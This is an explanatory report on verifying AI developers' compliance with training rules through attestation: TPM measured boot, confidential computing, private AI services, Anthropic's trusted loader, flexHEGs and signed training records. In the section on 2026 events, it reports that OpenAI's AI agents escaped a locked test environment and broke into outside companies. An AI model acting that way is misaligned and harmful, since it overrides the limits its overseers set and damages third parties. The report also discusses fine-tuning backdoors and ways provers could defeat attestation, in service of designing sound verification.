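# Attesting to an AI developer's software and organisation instead of inspecting its training compute

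## What has to be verified, and why compute was the first answer

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), an attestation is a signed statement backed by evidence that others can check. A machine can sign one about the software it is running, and a company can sign one about its own staff, structure and decisions. Regulators or rival developers could use such statements to find out whether an AI developer keeps to a rule, such as a limit on training new models. The main alternative is compute inspection, in which outsiders examine the chips and data centres by counting chips, visiting sites, or measuring power and network traffic.

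An AI developer might claim that a cluster in one of its data centres serves an approved model and trains nothing. A cluster is a large group of AI chips linked so that they can share one job. Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training is the long computation, often lasting months, that produces a new model or changes an old one. A visitor would see the same equipment whether the cluster was serving or training. A regulator would therefore need other evidence to believe the claim, and so would a competitor that had promised to stop training if this developer stopped too.

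*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two parties from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, makes a claim about its computing, and the verifier, which may be a public body or a third party, checks it. Checking starts with declared workloads, which are the computing jobs that the prover has reported. The report might include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data and the code, preferably in a form that lets the verifier run tests on them without taking them away. The verifier does not trust the report, but uses it as something definite to test.

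### Three tests for a declaration

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into parts that come down to three tests. One is whether the declaration is accurate, meaning that the cluster actually ran the listed jobs. If the developer declares that the cluster spent the week serving one model, the verifier needs evidence that users' answers came from that model and not from an undisclosed successor.

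An accurate declaration can still describe a breach, so the declared work also has to obey the rule. Baker and colleagues mention a developer that honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences, and another that declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices the missing approval. To check the word "approved" in the opening claim, someone has to compare the model on the cluster with the model the regulator examined.

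The remaining test is completeness, meaning that the declarations omit no significant computing. A prover can hide work in the spare capacity of a declared cluster or in a cluster it has never mentioned. "Trains nothing" is a completeness claim, and it is much harder to support than "serves an approved model" because records of the jobs a prover ran don't show that it ran no others. A signed report from one machine also gives no information about machines that send no reports. Sensors can help detect some hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current drawn by a single chip and caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, though the simulated operator did not tune its disguises against the detector.

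A prover that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues therefore expect a scheme to detect violations about as often as its weakest part does. This matters for attestation because even flawless signed records of declared work are of little use if nobody knows how many data centres the developer has. They confine their scheme to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Covering smaller workloads would require more precise methods and would bring in smaller clusters and even consumer hardware.

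### Why chips became the usual thing to check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the standard case for basing verification on compute. Training a frontier model (one at least as capable as today's best general-purpose systems) requires an enormous amount of compute, and the amount used had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The equipment fills large buildings, so outsiders might be able to find it. Chips are physical, and a supplier can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can quantify what chips do, for example in operations per second. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

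The alternatives to tracking chips looked worse. Electricity has many uses besides AI, and algorithms and data take up almost no space, so Baker and colleagues expect that accounting for any of these would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. A verifier also can't establish what a finished model is by examining its internals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged the techniques for understanding the inner workings of such models inadequate for proving anything to another party.

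Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used these properties of chips in a worked design for policing large training runs (Chinchilla was a language model of the time). The design treats the developer, or prover, as a "covert adversary", which is willing to break the rule but only if it can still appear to comply. The developer's chips carry firmware (built-in software) that interrupts work at random moments and logs a fingerprint of the model weights then in memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors later find a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to supply a transcript that accounts for it, and the verifier tests whether training again from that transcript would have led to the same weights. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors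 know how many the developer owns and can draw a random sample.

The sampling keeps the cost down. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries an incriminating fingerprint. Inspectors who examine s chips miss every time with probability (1 − q)^s, so if they want to catch a violator with probability p they need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

A training run of about 10^25 operations needs some 115,000 chip-days on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. To finish in a month, the developer must use at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. If each chip logs a fingerprint once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding one by the end of the month, so q, the share of the stock holding a fingerprint from the run, is about 3.6%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must examine 63 chips a month; Shavit's own figure is 771 a year. A run thirty times smaller,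 the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, would require about 24,300 inspections a year from the same stock. For the larger run, and a world stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in the field in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps in the proposal. Makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Data-centre chips also do jobs such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to go without the logging firmware. The guarantee would then be much less complete, because it would cover only the chips that the prover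 allows the verifier to monitor.

### What a count of chips leaves open

A more basic difficulty, which Shavit also states, is that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge produce reactor fuel and bomb material. AI verification is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because a nuclear inspector can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is, but nobody has an equivalent test for model weights.

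Many of the rules under discussion depend on this difference. Those listed by Baker and colleagues include requirements to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, apply certain safeguards, or halt work on a model whose risks the developer cannot manage. Knowing that a developer owns 100,000 chips and kept them busy does not show whether it followed any of these rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly notes that power meters and network monitors fitted to existing chips give no access to the content of a computation. The evidence is in the code, the data and the test results, and for some rules it has to come from people. If a developer promises not to release a model until a safety team has agreed, no chip holds a physical trace of whether the team was free to refuse. Baker and colleagues mostly leave rules about a company's ownership structure and general security outside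 their framework, although they think whistleblowers and similar methods could help there.

Shavit's design is only partly compute inspection. The verifier counts and samples the chips to check completeness, but relies on attestations to learn what the chips did and whether it was allowed. These attestations are signed firmware and transcripts kept by the developer itself. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than their names suggest, and the practical question is how much signed statements can verify and how much still requires people to visit data centres.

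The idea of starting from a developer's statements is also older than the chip-monitoring schemes. It goes back at least to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. AI companies were then publishing ethics principles that outsiders had no means of testing. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning claims precise enough to be false, for which people can bring evidence and arguments. They grouped the ways of supporting such claims under three headings:

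- Institutions, which shape people's incentives and make their conduct visible, for instance through audits by outside firms.
- Software, which covers evidence about a particular AI system, such as a trail of records showing how the developer built and used it.
- Hardware, which includes chips with a protected area that can report which program it has loaded (a trusted execution environment), as well as precise accounts of computing power.

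Only three of the ten recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concern hardware, and only one of those concerns measuring compute. The paper describes an AI system as software that runs on physical machines under the direction of people in an organisation, and warns that looking at any one of these alone could mislead. It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all. An auditor could not verify a developer's promise that "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", for example, though evidence could at least refute the claim that "This cluster trains nothing".

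### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

The value of a signed statement depends on who receives it. Shavit distinguishes domestic oversight, where a government checks companies inside its borders, from international oversight, where governments or international bodies check companies and governments in several countries.

A domestic regulator can require a company to keep records, and can seek civil and criminal penalties if the records are false. An attestation with moderate technical security may be enough here, because the people who sign a forged one risk punishment. Brundage and colleagues observe that arms control between states has no outside authority to force compliance, so states mostly rely on reciprocity, meaning that if one breaks the agreement, the others may too. A government also has far more means to cheat than a company does. It can press several firms into one hidden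 project and give skilled engineers unlimited time alone with the chips. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect a chip's attestation features to fail under those conditions, which is why the 2023 design sends inspectors to look for signs of physical tampering.

Some proposals fall between the two settings. In September 2026, a group of state lawmakers called on the frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed. The American companies in such a pact would all be subject to the same national law, but the third party checking them would not automatically have a regulator's power to demand documents or impose penalties.

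### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For several years verification was mainly a research topic, because no leading developer had tied its own conduct to it. Anthropic did so in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a statement by the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and warned that AI systems might come to design their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", but it did not claim that such verification existed. It wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that a developer that cheated while the rest paused could inherit the lead.

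There were reasons to discount the offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that in February it had dropped a pledge never to train a system without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer said then that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. But if having to stop alone was the real obstacle, verification would remove it. And a promise to pause when others verifiably pause commits nobody to anything until someone builds a way to check.

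In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace their work. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to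 slow down alone, according to the letter's text as reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Not everyone wanted those tools. In reply to Anthropic's June statement, the Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that a pause could not work, and that if it did, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of information technology worldwide. Attestation avoids part of this problem, since a developer can sign a statement about its own machines without anyone searching anyone else's. The problem remains when checking that the declarations are complete, because finding an undeclared cluster means searching places where no cluster has been declared.

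## How a machine proves which software it is running

The smallest claim that a developer can attest to concerns a single machine. Suppose a regulator has reviewed a program for serving an approved model and wants to know whether a particular server is running it. Remote attestation gets the answer from a part of the hardware that the operator's software cannot alter. The regulator can't rely on a reply from the server's software, because altered software can return whatever answer its author chose. Bursell observes in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that someone who doesn't trust an operator to run a program correctly also has no reason to trust the operator's report of having done so.

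Two kinds of hardware can prove which software a machine is running. A trusted platform module (TPM) is usually a small separate chip that records the software its host computer loads. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also isolates the program from the rest of the machine, typically by encrypting its memory, so that even an administrator can't read or change it. Early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the newer type that AI companies use, the confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, so ordinary AI programs can run inside one with few changes. AMD and Intel processors support confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100 chips have a protected mode with its own attestation. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical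 method, can show without any trusted chip that a particular model produced an output, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

### From the factory key to the signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret, often by fusing it into the circuits, and keeps it where the operator's software cannot read it. The chip uses the secret to sign reports, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a private AI service, AMD's processors derive their signing key from the fused secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. If someone reinstalls an old, insecure version, the key changes and the verifier can tell.

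When the machine starts, it loads its software in stages. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, gives an example with three layers: code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and the kernel (the core of the operating system). The read-only code computes a hash of the bootloader, which is a short number of fixed length calculated from the file. Any change to the file gives a completely different number. The read-only code records this hash before it starts the bootloader, which then does the same for the kernel. An altered bootloader's hash is therefore already on record by the time the bootloader is running. Engineers call each recorded hash a measurement.

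The record sits in a register inside the TPM. Software cannot write a value of its choice there, but can only "extend" the register. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for these chips, defines extending as replacing the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement joined together:

R_new = H(R_old || m)

Here m is the measurement, H is the hash function, and || means joining end to end. If the register starts at zero and the machine loads three stages with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends up holding

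R₃ = H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃).

A toy hash function shows the effect. It joins two three-digit numbers into a six-digit number, divides that by 997 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's measurement is 412, the bootloader's is 285 and the kernel's is 731. After the firmware is measured, the register holds 412. Joining 412 and 285 gives 412285, which leaves a remainder of 524. Joining 524 and 731 gives 524731, which leaves 309. Now suppose someone changes a file in the bootloader, so that its measurement becomes 118.

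| Stage | Measurement | Register, original software | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 285 (altered: 118) | 524 | 357 |
| Kernel | 731 | 309 | 805 |

The final value is 805 instead of 309, even though the firmware and the kernel are unchanged. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original kernel before the original bootloader would give 204.

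The toy function has a weakness that a real one must not have. The altered bootloader could report 235 in place of the kernel's true measurement, because 357235 leaves a remainder of 309. Real TPMs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a way to find such a number short of trying about 2^256 candidates. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software can add measurements but can't remove them, because the hash works in only one direction. Restarting the machine clears the register but also restarts the measuring.

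Real machines record far more than three items. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 measurements from one machine running Ubuntu. The single final value can't show which file differs, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the final value from the log and compares it with the register, so an edited log won't match. According to *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, a TPM has between 8 and 24 registers. By convention, most of them work in pairs, with one for code and the other for its settings.

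To collect this evidence, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM puts the nonce and the register values into a report and signs it with an attestation key. The TPM uses this key only on data it generated itself, so malicious software can't get it to sign an invented report. The nonce prevents the operator from saving a report made while the machine was running the right software and presenting it later. But the nonce doesn't show when the measurements were taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have produced them long before it signed the report, for example at its last restart.

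The verifier then checks a chain of certificates. One certificate authenticates the chip's attestation key, another authenticates the key that signed the first certificate, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key, which the verifier already holds. Without this chain, as Gloria Z puts it, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the values that the reviewed program should produce. If they match, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip from a known maker recorded the loading of exactly this software.

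### What makes a matching hash informative

For routers and other network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues assume that the manufacturer will usually supply the expected value in a signed file, and they leave the owner to decide whether the software is right for the job. A regulator has more to do, because its reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, while the machine measures the compiled program that other software generates from that text. A developer could give the reviewers one text and compile another, and nobody could tell from the hash.

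A reproducible build closes this gap. The developer fixes every input to the compilation, including the tools and any borrowed code, by listing the hash of each. Anyone who repeats the build gets an identical program, bit for bit, so the regulator can compute the expected measurement itself. Most software is not yet built this way, because the finished file often includes details of the machine that built it or the time of the build.

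Build provenance is a weaker substitute. A build service that both sides trust compiles the program and signs a statement that the resulting file came from that source code. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that defines security levels for this process. The regulator doesn't have to repeat the build, but it must trust the service.

A verifier could check who signed the software instead of which software it is. The Trusted Computing Group describes both options. Checking the signer is easier to maintain, since an update from the same signer passes without the verifier needing a new expected value. This convenience is a drawback for a rule on AI development, because if the developer signs its own code, the signature proves only that the developer approved it.

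The model must be measured as well as the program, and the procedure must be exact. Gloria Z warns that if the procedure doesn't specify the order in which to hash the weights, or takes the hash too early in the loading process, two quite different models could have the same hash even if the hash function has no flaw.

Even a perfect match covers only the machine that was checked. The developer might run the reviewed version wherever it expects a check and a different version elsewhere. A public release log makes this harder. The developer adds the hash of every release to a list that doesn't allow deletions, and users' devices connect only to servers whose software is on the list. The log can't prevent a bad release, but it leaves a permanent record that outsiders can find and ask about.

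### Private AI services already work this way

Several companies have combined these parts into working products because their customers want to send private messages and documents to a large model without letting the company that runs it read them. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, a provider of private access to AI models, all run services built on TEEs, and Gloria Z finds a common pattern in their published designs. The user's device asks for an attestation, checks it, and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

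Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and promised to publish the software image of every production version and record each one in a tamper-proof log. It also said that users' devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that the company's engineers be unable to bypass the protections, even in an emergency, or load extra software while a server is running.

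The system originally ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes its extension to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, to guard against someone adding a tampered machine. The full protections were to be phased in during a preview period that summer.

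WhatsApp's service for summarising unread messages and suggesting replies runs on AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. At start-up, the confidential virtual machine requests a signed report from the Nvidia chip and compares it with expected values from Nvidia. The virtual machine shuts down if they differ. The user's phone then checks the virtual machine's own report against a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, before it sends any messages. The phone connects through a third-party relay that hides its internet address, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't pick out one user and direct that person's messages to a compromised server.

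Tinfoil's design accounts for settings and attached chips, which measuring the program alone would miss. Tinfoil's measurement covers a configuration file and a small program that runs first, which enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the attached AI chips, and adds the results to the signed report.

A regulator could make the same check as a customer's phone. Gloria Z suggests that a company could let a treaty auditor request attestations from all its deployments, which would identify the software without revealing any user's data. The developer could add a rule to that software, for example that every request must pass a safety filter, and the hash would then cover the filter too. People would still have to read the code to check that it enforces the rule. Commercial demand also funds much of the engineering, so regulators would not have to.

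Commercial attestation systems can still have serious flaws. NCC Group (2025) audited the WhatsApp service, including its attestation and release log. A second audit, described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), found 28 issues before launch, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. One was that the attestation reports contained no timestamp or nonce, so an attacker who had compromised a server once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and gave written reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed. The software was still difficult to reproduce fully. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in the idea of a TEE, but expected other companies to repeat them. Meta is a large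 company with strong reasons to get this right, and it needed outside auditors to find these problems. A regulator should expect at least as many problems in a system that a developer builds only because a rule requires it.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

The services described so far use attestation to decide whether to send data. Attestation can also determine whether a machine may run a model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published alongside a report Anthropic wrote with the security firm Pattern Labs, sketches such a system for Claude. It describes research in progress and does not commit Anthropic to a product.

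Anthropic's engineers change most of their serving software often, and attesting to all of it would mean constantly approving new measurements. So they leave most of it untrusted and move the sensitive work into a small loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else. Users' requests first reach another server, which decrypts each one, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. After that, only the loader can decrypt the requests and pass them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which is supposed to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code.

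A TPM measures each stage of the loader's start-up. The loader's machine then sends the resulting attestation to a keyserver, a computer that holds the decryption keys. The attestation must show that the loader is isolated from other programs, runs the signed and reviewed code, and has its debugging features switched off. If it doesn't, the keyserver withholds the keys, and the machine can't decrypt its copy of the weights.

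Under this arrangement, a failed check has an immediate consequence, which a report to a regulator would not have. Control of the keyserver matters most, because whoever has it decides which environments count as trusted. Anthropic says it is exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers. If a regulator ran one of them, and an encrypted copy of the weights could not be decrypted without its key, the developer could not use that copy to serve the model on unapproved software. The developer might have kept another copy, however. Anthropic also mentions requiring a safety classifier's signature before the loader runs a model, and limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold decrypted weights.

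An acknowledged gap in the sketch is that methods for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI chip were not yet well established. Anthropic would therefore rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the software that separates virtual machines. That arrangement is reasonable for protecting Claude's weights from theft, but it is less convincing as evidence to a rival that suspects Anthropic itself.

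### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation reduces the number of people a verifier must trust, but some remain. The chain has to start with a component that nothing else measures, called the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group defines it as a component that must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Outsiders can only learn how the manufacturer built it and have experts assess the design.

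The manufacturer's keys are the most sensitive part of the system. Anyone who controls the root key, or can persuade its owner to certify a false key, can produce valid reports about any software without having a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the system to accept, because the verifier has to depend on a few companies, chiefly AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The factory is also a weak point. A manufacturer that generates keys outside the chip must protect them while copying them in, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the keys used for that protection need protecting too. Generating the key inside the chip avoids the copying, but someone must still make sure that the manufacturer certifies the right public key.

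Physical access is a bigger problem for AI rules than for the products that TEEs were made for. A cloud customer mainly worries about a dishonest administrator attacking through software, and locked cages and cameras keep most other people away from the chips. A developer under verification may own the building and everything that secures it. Fedorkow and colleagues advise owners to defend their devices physically, which assumes that the owner wants the attestation to be honest. Trail of Bits reports that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and that Meta had to add controls over which processors its service would trust. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial TEEs, and some of their results undermine private AI services like those Apple and WhatsApp run. If a developer obtained even one chip's attestation key, it could sign false reports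 in that chip's name.

A flawless chip can also give a true report that leaves out something important. Auditors of WhatsApp's service found settings and hardware descriptions that affected the software but were not measured. An insider could have used them to change what the software did, and the report would still have passed. Meta now restricts which settings the system accepts and includes the hardware descriptions in the measured start-up. Gloria Z thinks omissions like these may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because exploiting them does not require breaking any cryptography.

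The measurements also describe the software as the machine loaded it, but a program can change once it is running. An intruder who gains control of the kernel, for instance, might replace files that the start-up process measured correctly. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running programs from their scheme because it is a much larger problem. Designers of private AI services instead try to limit what anyone could change. They strip the operating system down to what the model needs and omit the tools administrators normally use to log in or install software. This lowers the risk, but a fault in the remaining code can still let an intruder in.

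A verifier can't approve a system permanently. When researchers find a flaw in a chip's firmware, reports from machines running the old version can no longer be trusted, even though their signatures remain valid. Somebody has to maintain the list of acceptable versions and be willing to reject machines that were acceptable the day before. Checking one server also doesn't show whether the same hardware runs a second program that produces no reports. For a large training job, the verifier needs evidence from thousands of chips together.

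### The same report at home and under a treaty

A domestic regulator can manage most of these weaknesses because its legal powers can make up for moderate technical security. AMD and Nvidia sell to many customers and would risk their whole business if they forged reports for one AI developer. The developer would need several employees who have the rare skills to break a modern TEE and who would keep quiet about it.

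Some AI developers make their own hardware. Google makes the Titan chip and its own AI accelerators, and Apple built Private Cloud Compute on processors it designed itself. When such a company attests to its software with a chip it made, the prover and the manufacturer are the same party, so the signature adds much less to the company's own statement unless another firm's chip confirms the measurement.

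Under a treaty, the protection that comes from separate interests largely disappears. Gloria Z writes that commercial designers have in mind an operator who wants to cut corners, whereas a state that wants to train models in secret may have a capable intelligence service and influence over chip companies. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so China would have little reason to accept their signatures as proof of what an American developer was running. The United States would have as little reason to accept a Chinese manufacturer's signatures about a Chinese developer.

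Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that improving today's products will be enough. Commercial chip makers rush new chips to market and skimp on security testing as a result, and buyers can seldom judge how secure the chips are. The protective features are also often tied closely to the rest of a company's private design, so governments could not easily make other manufacturers copy them. Gloria Z is more optimistic and thinks most of the known flaws could be fixed with years of testing, but agrees that commercial TEEs are not acceptable for a treaty today and that AI companies gain little from defending against a hostile state.

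### Replies to the trust problem

If the manufacturer publishes the design of the security component, experts from every country can look for faults and hidden weaknesses. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already produce open designs, and some open security chips have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. A published design may still contain weaknesses that are hard to find. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the component together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice without a good technical reason would attract attention.

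A published design also says nothing about what a factory actually produced. Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each bloc in the factories, send finished chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and take a random sample apart to compare the circuits with the design. If inspectors sample each device with probability p and a cheat has slipped in n compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is

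1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one in a thousand devices is sampled and 1,000 are compromised, the chance of discovering at least one is 63%. The month-long training run in Shavit's example used 3,800 chips, and if all of them were compromised, the chance would be 98%. With ten compromised chips, it would be 1%. The method is therefore much better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough.

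Another reply is to require keys from several parties. Apple, when it uses Google's data centres, relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components whose compromise could expose user data. A forger would need both vendors' cooperation or a way to break both chips. This is available now and would help a domestic regulator, but it does little for a treaty as long as all the vendors come from one country.

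A verifier can also depend less on manufacturers' keys by installing its own. Fedorkow and colleagues allow the owner of a device to inspect it, load a new key in a secure place, and use that key for attestation from then on. A regulator's staff could do the same in a developer's data centre. The regulator would still need to trust the chip's design, and its staff would have to visit in person, though possibly only once for each machine. Gloria Z mentions a more ambitious possibility, a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny irregularities in its material so that the manufacturer has no key to copy.

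Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these ideas in purpose-built hardware. Every AI chip would be sealed in a secure enclosure with an extra guarantee processor. The processor would make verifiable statements about what the chip had done and could also restrict what it did next, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to open it. If two blocs could not agree on a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs ever differed. Each bloc could then trust the result without trusting the other's processor, and other countries could trust it as long as the two blocs did not collude. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the device's cost.

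The enclosure is harder to share. Mathematicians can verify parts of a processor's logic, but the science of physical tamper protection is less established, and a mechanism that compares two processors is only as secure as the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or letting each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would then have a strong motive to make them hard to breach.

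No such system is in service. Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEGs to be improvised additions to particular chips, and these early versions might not even be designed to satisfy a rival state. They think a basic version of the international arrangements could grow fairly quickly, but a high degree of assurance would take longer. Meanwhile, the powerful chips already sold without the mechanism would need a separate register, and someone would have to check that their owners had not gathered them in an undeclared data centre.

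## Attesting a whole training run

A report from one server identifies the program it loaded. A large training run spreads one job over thousands of chips for months, and the rules governments have written so far apply to the whole job. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators rely on the developer's own figure and have no independent technical way to check it. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. At eight chips to a server, a full account of that run would need reports from 2,048 servers, all consistent with one another.

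### What a full statement binds together

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, want companies to check models and code from outside before admitting them to their own systems. They would have whoever trained a model sign a record of:

- the training data, with versions and the rule for sampling from it
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment, including the versions of important libraries
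- the settings, such as the batch size, the learning rate and the random seeds
- the type of chip and its driver software
- the start and end times, a hash of the logs, and hashes of the files the run produced, including the final weights

The signed record identifies the model by its hash, so nobody can pass the record off as that of a different model. Tan and colleagues propose a design but have no results yet.

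A regulator would also want to know which weights a run started from. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on one run, then continues from the result with another 8 × 10^24. Each run is below the European threshold, but together they exceed it. If each record includes a hash of the starting weights, the verifier can see that the second run began where the first ended, and can add up their operations. Ansari lists further training of an existing model among the known loopholes in compute thresholds. Another is distillation, in which a new model learns from a larger model's answers. An accurate record of the training data would reveal distillation, but the starting weights would not.

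The data and weights are too large and too secret to hand over, so the developer publishes hashes of them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, combine the main items into one number that the developer publishes before training starts:

c = H(H(S) || R_data || R_0)

S is a machine-readable description of the procedure, including the model's design and the settings. R_data and R_0 are Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. To compute a Merkle root, software hashes every item, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains. A developer that trained a model on a billion documents can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset by supplying about 30 hashes, without revealing the other documents.

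Once c is public, the developer can't change any of these items without detection. But c only records a plan. The developer might still train on something else, and the finished weights would not reveal this. Evidence that the developer followed the plan could come from attested hardware, from repeating parts of the training, or from a mathematical proof.

### Attested hardware

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a small working example called AICert. After the usual measured start-up, the server's TPM binds the training procedure, data and resulting weights together in a signed certificate. A verifier who has a copy of the data can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

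AICert covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. But they also acknowledge that they had not addressed how to detect poisoned data. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the certificate only identifies the dataset, and someone still has to examine its contents.

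Extending this to a cluster requires securing the links between servers as well as collecting a certificate from each one. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results. If the links are open, an unmeasured machine could join in and feed the model data that appears in no record, even if every server proves which software it runs. The servers would therefore have to check one another's attestations, encrypt the traffic between them, and repeat the process whenever someone replaces a broken chip.

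In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that span several chips, which made it better suited to small single-chip checks than to frontier training. Ansari took this claim from an earlier paper on flexHEGs and applied it to Nvidia's H100. Nvidia had indicated it would add multi-chip support in a later generation, so the limit may not apply to newer hardware. Supporting the eight chips in one server would still fall far short of covering 2,048 servers. Overall, Ansari judges that TEEs need more research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI workloads.

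A cluster has one security advantage over a single machine. A developer could not fake a large part of it with one stolen attestation key, because a verifier expecting reports from 16,384 different chips would notice if the same chip kept appearing. The developer would have to break many chips or obtain the manufacturer's own key.

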